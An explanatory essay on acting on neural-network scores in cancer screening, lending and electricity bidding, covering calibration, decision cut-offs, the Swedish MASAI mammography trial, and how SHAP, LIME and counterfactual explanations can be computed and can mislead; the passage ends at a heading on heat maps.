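# Acting on neural-network scores in diagnosis, credit and electricity bidding: the evidence users need

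## What happens when a model's score becomes a reason to act?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets using past cases with known outcomes. Given the details of a new case, the function returns a score, such as the probability that a scan shows cancer, the probability that a borrower will default, or a forecast of the electricity price later in the evening. Doctors, lenders and electricity traders act on these scores when they order a biopsy, refuse a loan, or hold back battery power they could have sold. Decision trees and older statistical formulas also produce scores, and lenders appear to use these more than neural networks.

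To act on a score, someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Anyone who wants to check a single decision therefore has to examine both the score and the cut-off.

### How a network computes a score

In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) trained a network small enough to describe in full. It used 23 inputs, such as credit limit, age and payment history, to predict which credit-card customers would default. Networks that read scans take pixel brightnesses as inputs and have many more layers, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

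The network first multiplies each of the 23 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the value of one "hidden unit". There are 64 such units, each with its own weights, so each responds to a different blend of the inputs. In symbols, unit *j* has the value

h_j = tanh(b_j + w_j1·x_1 + … + w_j23·x_23).

The network then combines the 64 values, again with weights, into two totals, one for default and one for repayment. A last formula turns the totals into a probability:

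score = e^(z_default) / (e^(z_default) + e^(z_repay)).

If the two totals are equal, the score is 50%. If the repayment total is 2 higher, the probability of default is about 12%. The network has 1,666 adjustable numbers, including constants.

To set those numbers, the computer starts with random weights, runs past customers through the network, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. A default adds 2.3 to the penalty if the network gave the customer a score of 10%, but only 0.5 if the score was 60%. Horel and colleagues trained their network on 25,000 customers and tested it on another 5,000, of whom it misclassified about 18.7%.

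A late payment feeds into all 64 units, and its effect on the score depends on the customer's other inputs, so none of the network's 1,666 numbers is a reason in the ordinary sense. For comparison, Horel and colleagues also fitted two models that a person can follow by hand. Logistic regression, an older method, has no hidden layer and gives each input one weight that is the same for everybody. The other model, a decision tree, reaches an answer after at most four yes-or-no questions.

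A score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out positive. The penalty used in training pushes a network towards calibration on the cases it learned from, but doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere. At a clinic where the disease is half as common, closer to 5% of the patients scored 10% may have it. Calibration is also a property of groups, so it doesn't ensure that scores distinguish between individuals. If 5% of a population has a disease, a model that gives everybody a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose whom to test.

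### How a cut-off turns the score into an action

Suppose a doctor judges that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. Let *p* be the patient's probability of cancer, and count the harm of a needless biopsy as 1. The expected harm of doing the biopsy is 1 − *p*, because the biopsy is needless if there is no cancer, and the expected harm of skipping it is 49*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, so the doctor should biopsy above 2%. Among patients with a 2% probability, the doctor accepts 49 needless biopsies for each cancer found. A colleague who thought a missed cancer was only 19 times as bad would set the cut-off at 5% and not biopsy a patient with a score of 3%.

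A lender can do the same sum in money. Suppose a loan earns 800 if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. The lender therefore accepts an applicant at 10%, with an expected profit of 120, and refuses one at 13%, with an expected loss of 84. The sum doesn't include any harm the refusal does to the applicant. If the lender charged more, so that a repaid loan earned 1,200, the cut-off would rise to 16.7% and the applicant at 13% would be accepted with the same score, assuming the higher charge didn't make default more likely.

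For a battery, the score is a forecast price. Suppose the owner can sell a stored megawatt-hour now for $90, or wait for a 20% chance of $400 and an 80% chance of $40. Ignoring losses and wear, waiting is worth 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 40 = $112 on average. That is above the cut-off, the $90 on offer, so the owner waits. Four times out of five the owner will end up selling for $40, which is $50 less than selling at once would have brought, but waiting was still the better bet on that forecast. A critic would do better to question the forecast than the decision, because selling now would have been right if the real chance of $400 had been below about 14%. An owner who needs steady income might accept the forecast and still prefer the certain $90.

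People can therefore dispute the score and the cut-off separately, and they need different evidence for each. A patient's 3% probability of cancer is a factual claim that can be checked against the scan, the records and how often similar patients had the disease. Data about the model cannot settle whether 3% is enough for a biopsy, because that depends on how someone weighs the harms and expense of a biopsy against those of missing a cancer. The patient and the hospital may weigh them differently.

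Poor calibration can make the two hard to tell apart. If a model's scores are twice the true frequency, a hospital that biopsies above a score of 2% is biopsying above a risk of 1%. It is then acting as though a missed cancer were 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a figure nobody chose. Accuracy figures can also hide a cut-off. An error rate like the 18.7% above normally uses a cut-off of 50%, counting a customer as a predicted defaulter when default is more likely than not. The lender in the example would refuse people at 11.8%, so an applicant can learn little from that error rate about the mistakes this lender would make.

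### Who has to check the decision

A radiologist, loan officer or trader who receives a model's score has to decide, often within minutes, whether to follow it in that particular case. Useful evidence arrives before they act and helps them identify the cases the model gets wrong.

The patient or applicant usually becomes involved later, knows their own circumstances better than anyone, and knows almost nothing about the model. An electricity bid, by contrast, does not concern a single person or company. It affects rival generators and, through the price, households that never learn of it.

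A regulator checks whether a firm kept to the rules, sometimes long after the event and across a very large number of decisions. Generating units in Australia's National Electricity Market averaged about 189,000 bids each in 2025, or more than 500 a day, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). The regulator cannot question a trader about each bid, so it depends on records.

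All three may ask for a case-level explanation, which is an account of why the model gave this score in this case, as opposed to how it behaves in general. Horel and colleagues computed both sorts. Across all customers, the latest repayment status mattered most to their network, but a refused applicant who has never paid late learns nothing from that ranking. (Methods for explaining a single score exist, and how far to trust them is a separate matter.)

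An applicant can use an explanation to seek recourse or to contest the decision. Seeking recourse means accepting that the decision was correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one, as when the applicant at 13% pays down a credit card and applies again. An applicant who contests the decision argues that it was wrong when it was made and should be reversed. If the score was 13% only because the file contained a stranger's missed payments, the applicant has grounds to contest, and paying down the card would not correct the error.

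Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, say that contestability includes scrutiny of the process and influence over later decisions, as well as the power to change an outcome. They distinguish it from explanation, because a person may fully understand a decision and still have no way to act on that understanding. The obstacles they list include trade secrets, unequal expertise and money, and systems that act faster than people can react. A five-minute electricity bid takes effect too quickly for anyone to object first, so it can only be reviewed afterwards.

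### Which models each sector uses

In medicine, most authorised AI products work on images. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted the 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list by function. Interpreting images and signals accounted for 57.5%, and decision support and prediction for 28.0%. Of the 125 entries on Australia's list, 38.4% were in the image and signal group. Radiology made up 76% of the 1,430 devices the FDA authorised up to December 2025, according to an analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Devices outside imaging include heart monitors that detect arrhythmia and software that predicts risk from physiological signals, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

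Those figures are broken down by function and specialty, so they don't show how many of the devices contain a neural network. Most of the imaging devices probably do. In the systematic review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 18 of 20 studies used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and one more combined deep learning with a tree-based model. But only five of the 20 reported any regulatory approval, so the review is better evidence about research than about products in clinics.

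*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. A tree-based model typically adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so it can be nearly as hard to interpret as a neural network. The supervisors warn against generalising from such a small sample.

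Still, the sample covers most of the large supervised banks that reported having an AI credit-scoring system in production. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, and the European Central Bank's annex to the article, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), puts those ten at about 67% of the total. That implies a total of only about 15 banks, when 110 had filed data for 2024.

Many of the others presumably rely on scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. The points are commonly derived from logistic regression. According to the consultancy Capco, statistical models in credit date back to the 1970s, and early scoring firms such as FICO used logistic regression and decision trees. It is uncertain how many loans are decided with scorecards today, because the ECB counted AI systems but not scorecards. The boundary between the two is also unclear, since Singh and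 colleagues note that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression is AI under the European Union's AI Act. Banks in the workshops tended to run their new models alongside the old tools, at least at first.

People make most of the lending decisions in the ECB's sample, with support from a model, but banks often automate small retail loans. At some banks, "human in the loop" means only that a person explains the decision to a customer who asks. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a bank that keeps the model and the inputs can recompute the same score when someone checks an old refusal.

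Electricity bidding runs largely on software that follows instructions set in advance. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules for the Australian market, explains that each generator there offers volumes of power at ten prices. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, and it sets one price for each region every five minutes. A generator's ten prices are fixed the day before, but it can rebid to move volume between them almost until the last moment. The battery in the example would hold its charge by moving its megawatt-hour from a low price to a high one.

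The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as using an algorithm with pre-defined instructions or rules to set some part of a bid with little or no human intervention. Such software now makes the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable generators. In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power writes that wind and solar farms can manage with simple strategies, but batteries need much more elaborate ones. Every large battery in the market uses some sort of bidding platform.

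Bidding systems use machine learning mostly for forecasting. Fluence (2026), which sells one of the most widely used platforms, told the regulator that its system forecasts prices with machine learning and then searches for the best bid within market rules, the battery's physical limits and constraints that traders set. A learned score can therefore be one part of a system that otherwise runs on fixed rules, and a bad bid may come from either part. Fluence's customers can also set a bid by hand. Neoen, a battery owner, argues in its submission *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that there is often no clear line between manual and automated bidding, since people set the objectives and software carries them out.

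Both companies were arguing against proposed disclosure requirements, so they had an interest in stressing human control. Fluence also said that reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy by trial and error, was impractical for the bidding itself because it cannot reliably respect limits such as a battery's warranty terms. AEMC staff wrote in July 2024 that they expected the market's pricing algorithms to use more machine learning over time.

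## If a model is accurate, why ask for reasons in a single case?

A radiologist, lender or trader can rarely say why a neural network gave a particular case its score. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about how much this matters once tests have shown that the scores are accurate. Some hold that good results are enough, as they are for a medicine whose mechanism nobody understands. Others reply that people who act on scores need reasons so they can tell when to disregard a score, and that people affected by scores need reasons so they can argue on their own behalf.

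### The argument from results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises the argument before criticising it. London notes that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works. For example, they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century because patients do better on it, though its mechanism is still uncertain. He argues that demanding more than good results from a diagnostic model therefore holds it to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. The demand could also harm patients, because a hospital that chose a model people can follow over a more accurate one they can't would miss more disease or order more needless tests.

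Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. The reasoning was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

London's argument applies to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. That describes much of medicine but fits electricity less well, because the rule that turns bids into a price is public even if rivals' plans are not. The argument also assumes that explainable models are less accurate, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable medical models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

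A model can also accurately predict something other than what its user needs to know. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the same scores to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Hospitals should test a model on the exact decision it will support, but someone has to notice the mismatch first, and an accuracy figure computed from the same records would not reveal it.

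Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to requiring explanations for a different reason. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that current methods are unlikely to do what people hope for individual patients, which is to earn clinicians' trust, show how a model reaches its decisions and reduce bias. They recommend thorough testing instead.

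Many explanations come from a second, simpler function that approximates the outputs of an opaque model, according to HealthExec's report on an article by Boris Babic and colleagues. The opaque model still makes the decisions, so the reason a doctor reads may not be the one that produced the score. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help clinicians understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify what they do. An experiment can settle whether it improves their decisions. The "false hope" argument concerns the methods now available, so it gives no reason to withhold facts that don't require them, such as which data went into a score and where the cut-off lies.

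### The argument for reasons

Buijsman's main reply accepts that results are what matter. A hospital or lender usually passes the score to a person who makes the final decision, so patients and applicants benefit from an accurate model only if that person uses it well, which people often fail to do. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. This was mostly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

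Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

These experiments show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments with the usual kinds of explanation have found little or no improvement. A few found that explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance. Buijsman suspects that current methods fail because they don't give people real understanding of the model. That may be right, but it is still only a hope that future methods will do better.

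Buijsman also argues that reasons help people correct mistakes after a decision is made. An applicant can accept every fact in a file and still object to how the lender interpreted those facts. Suppose a model treats a year without wages the same way whether the applicant lost a job or was caring for a baby. The applicant can't object to that without knowing that the gap affected the decision.

Other philosophers argue that people are owed reasons even when the results are good. Buijsman sets out two versions:

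- Kate Vredenburgh starts from the interest people have in looking after themselves within systems of rules. They need to plan ahead to get what they want, and to hold someone to account when they suffer a mistake or unfair treatment. They can do neither without knowing how decisions are made, so they have a right to an explanation.
- Seth Lazar starts from power. Organisations that use AI systems gain power over other people, and in a democracy those who hold power must use it through procedures that people can examine and challenge. An organisation that cannot explain its decisions fails that test, even if it uses its power for the common good.

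Vredenburgh's argument is strongest when a person can act on the reasons. A refused credit applicant can pay down a card or correct an error in a credit file, but a woman cannot change how her mammogram looks. Lazar's argument applies better to a lender that refuses credit than to a doctor who recommends a test the patient may decline.

An organisation can publish what its system is for, what data it uses and how often it makes mistakes. Buijsman argues that people could use this general information to oppose the system as a whole, but would still struggle to challenge a single decision. Similarly, a regulator can check for discrimination by comparing how a model treats different groups, without looking inside it, but the comparison won't show whether the model treated one applicant unfairly.

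Buijsman reads the argument from results as an appeal to John Rawls's idea that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. But a trial also lets the accused hear and answer the evidence, and many people would object to a machine that convicted slightly more of the guilty but gave no reasons.

### What the Swedish mammography trial found

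The argument for trusting a model because of its results is strongest when researchers have tested people and the model working together, on real patients, with a fair comparison. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in European screening.

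In the other group, deep-learning software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The scale aimed to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, so a 10 is a rank, not a probability of cancer. Radiologists could see the score while they worked. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. For the riskiest 1%, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

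The score therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but the radiologists chose whom to recall. They often disagreed with the software. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk and that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. They judged that the other 400 or so did not need further tests.

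Radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, against 262 in the control group. They recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer, and did 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, then counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

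Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years without it. Some were presumably caught early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused harm, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

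The findings of Hernström and colleagues give grounds for optimism, as 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the least aggressive cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

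MASAI largely meets Buijsman's objection that accurate models may not improve decisions, because it measured the radiologists' decisions. It doesn't show that a score alone is enough, because the radiologists also had the image and, for the higher scores, marks showing where to look. Nobody knows how well they would have done with only the score.

### What one woman cannot learn from the trial

MASAI found that this way of reading mammograms detects more cancers, on average, with hardly any more false alarms, but this average can't show a woman who is screened whether her own result is correct.

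If the clinic recalls her, the average for recalled women tells her little about her own case. About 30% of those in the AI group had cancer, but that figure combines obvious tumours with faint shadows, and she doesn't know which she has. Suppose instead that the clinic clears her and she finds a lump a year later. About 93% of the women in the AI group had a score below 10, or no score because the software failed. One radiologist read the mammograms of nearly all those with a score below 10, while two read each mammogram in the control group. A second radiologist might have seen her cancer, but the trial can't show whether that would have happened, because it compared groups of women and didn't have each mammogram read both ways. Women in the AI group did no worse as a group, but she may have done worse than she would have with two radiologists.

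Results for smaller groups help only a little. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, screening caught 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without. These figures are more relevant to a woman with dense breasts, but they are still averages. The researchers did not record ethnicity, and they used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, so the results are weaker evidence for women screened elsewhere.

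Her own records can show much of what she would want to know, including whether the image was clear, how many radiologists read it, what score they saw and whether they looked at the place where the lump later appeared. She can ask for all of this without anyone explaining how the network computed the score.

### How errors come to light in each sector

Doctors can check a positive result by examining tissue from a biopsy or surgery. In the AI group, they recalled 1,110 women and confirmed cancer in 338. They don't biopsy women with negative results, so they find a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. The MASAI researchers needed two years of follow-up to count such cases. Overdiagnosis can't be identified in an individual, because once surgeons remove a confirmed cancer, nobody can learn whether it would have done any harm.

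A lender finds out when it accepts someone who defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. Suppose the lender from the earlier example turns away 100 people with a score of 13%. If the score is right, the lender has avoided a loss. If the true default rate among them was 5%, it has refused 95 people who would have repaid and lost a profit of 46,000. The lender can't tell from its own repayment records which of these happened.

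Accuracy figures can have the same gap. Horel and colleagues trained and tested their network on people who already had credit cards, so its error rate doesn't cover people whom lenders had turned away. The lender in the example could fill the gap by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse for a score of 13%. If the score is right, it should expect to lose about 8,400. It could also check how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those who found a loan elsewhere may have been better risks than the rest.

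A battery owner learns within minutes what a bid earned, but one result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of a high price on each of 100 separate evenings and is accurate, the owner should see 20 high prices, give or take four. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only if the real chance was above about 14%, so even after 100 evenings the owner might not know whether to keep waiting.

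Rivals and households want to know what the price would have been if the battery had sold its power, which is harder to establish. Someone with all the bids could recompute the price for those five minutes, changing only the battery's bid. But the other bidders can rebid almost until the last moment, and might have done so if the battery's bid had been different, so the recomputed price is an estimate that the battery's owner can dispute.

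### Which demands for reasons survive

If there is good evidence that a model improves outcomes, nobody needs to understand its inner workings before people use it. If radiologists do better with a model than without it, in the setting where they will use it, a hospital that rejects it for lack of an explanation leaves patients worse off. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, despite the difficulties people have in using it, there is no objection to it based on results. Explanations might still improve accuracy, but researchers would have to show that people decide better with them before anyone could insist on them for that reason.

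The facts of a case need checking even if a model has excellent average results, because the model will still give a misleading score to an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payments. The applicant needs to see the file, and may not need an explanation of the network.

Even if the scores are accurate, the choice of cut-off also needs a justification. In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that scored 10. This was a judgement about how to balance the risk of missing cancers against radiologists' time. Another screening programme could accept the same scores and have a second radiologist read every mammogram that scored 8 or more.

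Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments apply in principle even to an accurate model, since they never depended on poor results, but how much they matter varies with the decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the arguments, found that some authors think the need for explanation grows with the consequences of a decision. Others think a large benefit that is unavailable in any other way can outweigh the lack of an explanation. Even Babic and colleagues, who oppose a general requirement for explanations in health care, accept that some settings justify giving up accuracy for a fairer procedure, according to HealthExec.

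Reasons for a single decision seem worth asking for in lending. The applicant can use them, the lender has little evidence about the people it refuses, and the lender's cut-off reflects its own profit and not the applicant's loss. A woman recalled after screening has less need for an explanation of her score, because the next tests will give her better reasons than any such explanation.

Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that a person's reasons don't depend on the model. One health insurer's software automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Every rejection then comes from someone who can explain it. A lender could do the same with loans. However, the employee would know that the software had not approved the application, and might judge it more harshly. If the model predicted default better than people do,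 the applicants about whom there was most doubt would also get the less accurate judgement.

Electricity bids need explaining because they can depend on a future price that nobody can yet observe. An owner may hold back power because a forecast predicts a better price later, or to push up the current price, and the bid and the resulting price can look the same in both cases. To tell the two motives apart, a regulator needs to know the forecast and the instructions the software was following when it made the bid.

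## How is a single score explained, and can the explanation be trusted?

Software can explain a single score in several ways. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A heat map colours the regions of a scan that contributed most to the score. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and a faithful one may reveal that the model relied on something absurd.

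A model with two inputs makes the methods easy to compare. Suppose a lender's model gives a default risk of 4% to applicants with neither high debt nor a missed payment, 16% to those with high debt only, 20% to those with a missed payment only, and 40% to those with both. The lender refuses anyone above 18%. An applicant with both high debt and a missed payment is refused and asks why.

### Dividing a score into shares

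One popular method uses the Shapley value, which in game theory divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general tool called SHAP, which divides a model's score among its inputs in the same way.

An applicant without the debt or the missed payment scores 4%, and the refused applicant, who has both, scores 40%. The method adds the two factors one at a time, in each order. If debt is added first, it raises the score by 12 points, and the missed payment raises it by another 24. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the score by 16 points, and debt raises it by another 20. Neither order is more correct, so the method averages them. Debt's share is 16 points and the missed payment's is 20, which add up to the 36-point difference between the two applicants.

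For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The value v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

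Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets three conditions. The starting value plus the shares must equal the score. A missing input must receive a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share must not fall. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that this proof doesn't guarantee a single answer in practice, because people can define v(S) in different ways.

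Changing only the comparison group can change the main reason given for a score. Suppose 20% of all applicants have high debt and, independently, 50% have a missed payment. The average score is then 15.2%. Giving everyone the refused applicant's high debt raises the average to 28%, and giving everyone the missed payment instead raises it to 24%. Debt therefore adds 12.8 points if it is counted first and 16 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 14.4. The missed payment adds 8.8 or 12, so its share is 10.4. A third option is to compare the applicant only with people the lender approves, of whom 80% have neither mark and 20% have high debt.

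| Comparison group | Average score | Share of high debt | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with neither mark | 4% | 16 | 20 |
| All applicants | 15.2% | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Approved applicants | 6.4% | 12.8 | 20.8 |

Debt leads in the second row because high debt is rarer among all applicants than missed payments are, so it does more to set this applicant apart. Every row is correct for the same model and person, but each answers a different question. The second row explains why the score is 40% rather than the average. That may be an odd question because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes, there may be no case with the average score. In this example, the average is 15.2%, and no applicant has that score.

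Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking for an explanation should deliberately choose the comparison group. In one of their examples, a model trained on data from the loan platform Lending Club gave a high-income borrower a 28% risk of default. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the explanation attributed 10 points to recently opened accounts and roughly nothing to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, those three factors received 2, 2 and 3 points. A borrower who saw only the first explanation would have concluded that those three factors played no part in the refusal.

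Comparing a refused applicant with approved ones seems the natural choice for a lender that must state its main reasons for refusal, but choosing which approved applicants to use still takes judgement. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) used this kind of comparison to compute exact shares for six groups of related inputs, and notes that shares adding up perfectly does not show that the comparison was appropriate. A large share for "revolving credit" also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

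There is also more than one way to fill in the inputs outside S. Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Knowing that an applicant lifts well then implies that he is a man, so lifting and sex receive equal shares, although the model ignores lifting. If the software instead fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, sex receives the whole share. Sarpong and Commey write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of people's finances.

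The computation needed for an exact calculation grows rapidly with the number of inputs. The credit-card network of Horel and colleagues has 23 inputs, which form about 8.4 million possible sets. Software therefore usually samples some of the sets at random, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs on the same model and case can rank different inputs first. The main reason given to an applicant could therefore change if the program were run again.

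### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to work near the case in question. The program creates many variations of the case by removing randomly chosen parts, such as words in a text or patches in an image. It asks the original model to score each variation, then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those scores, giving more influence to variations that resemble the original case. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

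Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the original model's score for variation *z* and π(z) is larger the closer *z* is to the case. A limit on the number of features keeps *g* short enough to read.

The lending example has only four possible variations. If all four count equally, the best fit starts at 2% and adds 16 points for high debt and 20 for a missed payment. This gives scores of 2%, 18%, 22% and 38%, each two points off. If the fit ignores the applicant with neither high debt nor a missed payment, who is furthest from the case, it adds 20 points for debt and 24 for the missed payment. It then matches the other three scores exactly but gives that applicant an impossible risk of −4%. Somebody has to choose how close counts as "near", and that choice can change the answer.

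Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes this kind of fit reproduce the Shapley values, but LIME normally uses others. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the sampling adds further uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, no weighted sum may be faithful to it. LIME can measure how badly the weighted sum fits, and they suggest showing users that figure. A lender who sends an applicant LIME's reasons without it omits the best available warning that those reasons may not reflect the original model.

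For neural networks, Horel and colleagues used a quicker method that needs no second model. They calculated how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly, squared the results, and expressed them as percentages. Ranking the inputs across 25,000 customers took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME, and the top inputs were similar. However, squaring removes the sign, so a customer can't tell from the percentages whether an input raised or lowered the score. The method also describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not capture the effect of a larger one, such as a missed payment.

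### Finding a change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, instead of dividing up the score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. In the two-mark example, the refused applicant would have scored 16% without the missed payment, and the lender would have approved the loan. Without the high debt, the score would have been 20%, which is still too high, so removing the missed payment is the only single change that would have won approval.

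This can conflict with an attribution. High debt was the main reason for the score when the comparison was with all applicants, yet an applicant who paid off the debt for that reason would be refused again. The attribution explains the difference between 40% and 15.2% and does not use the 18% cut-off.

With many inputs, a computer has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that solves

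min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the gap between the altered case's score and the target score y′. The second is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The program repeatedly increases λ, which gives the first term more weight, until it finds a nearby case that reaches the target.

The suggested changes depend heavily on how distance is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 and race values such as 0.3. They then divided each change by how much that input typically varies between people, added up the results without squaring them, and restricted race to its two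 recorded values. This made the suggestions readable. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with a test score of 34.0. For the two Black students among the five examples, the changes also included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to alter the result. The method also assumes that each input can change without affecting the others. Someone who clears a debt may have to empty a savings account, which could change the score too. And an accurate counterfactual may be no help in getting a better result, since nobody can undo a payment they really missed. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, so that people can find one that suits their circumstances.

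The great advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can easily check it by entering the altered case and seeing whether the decision changes. This test does not establish whether the original decision should be reversed, which depends on whether the missed payment was really the applicant's.

### Heat maps for medical images

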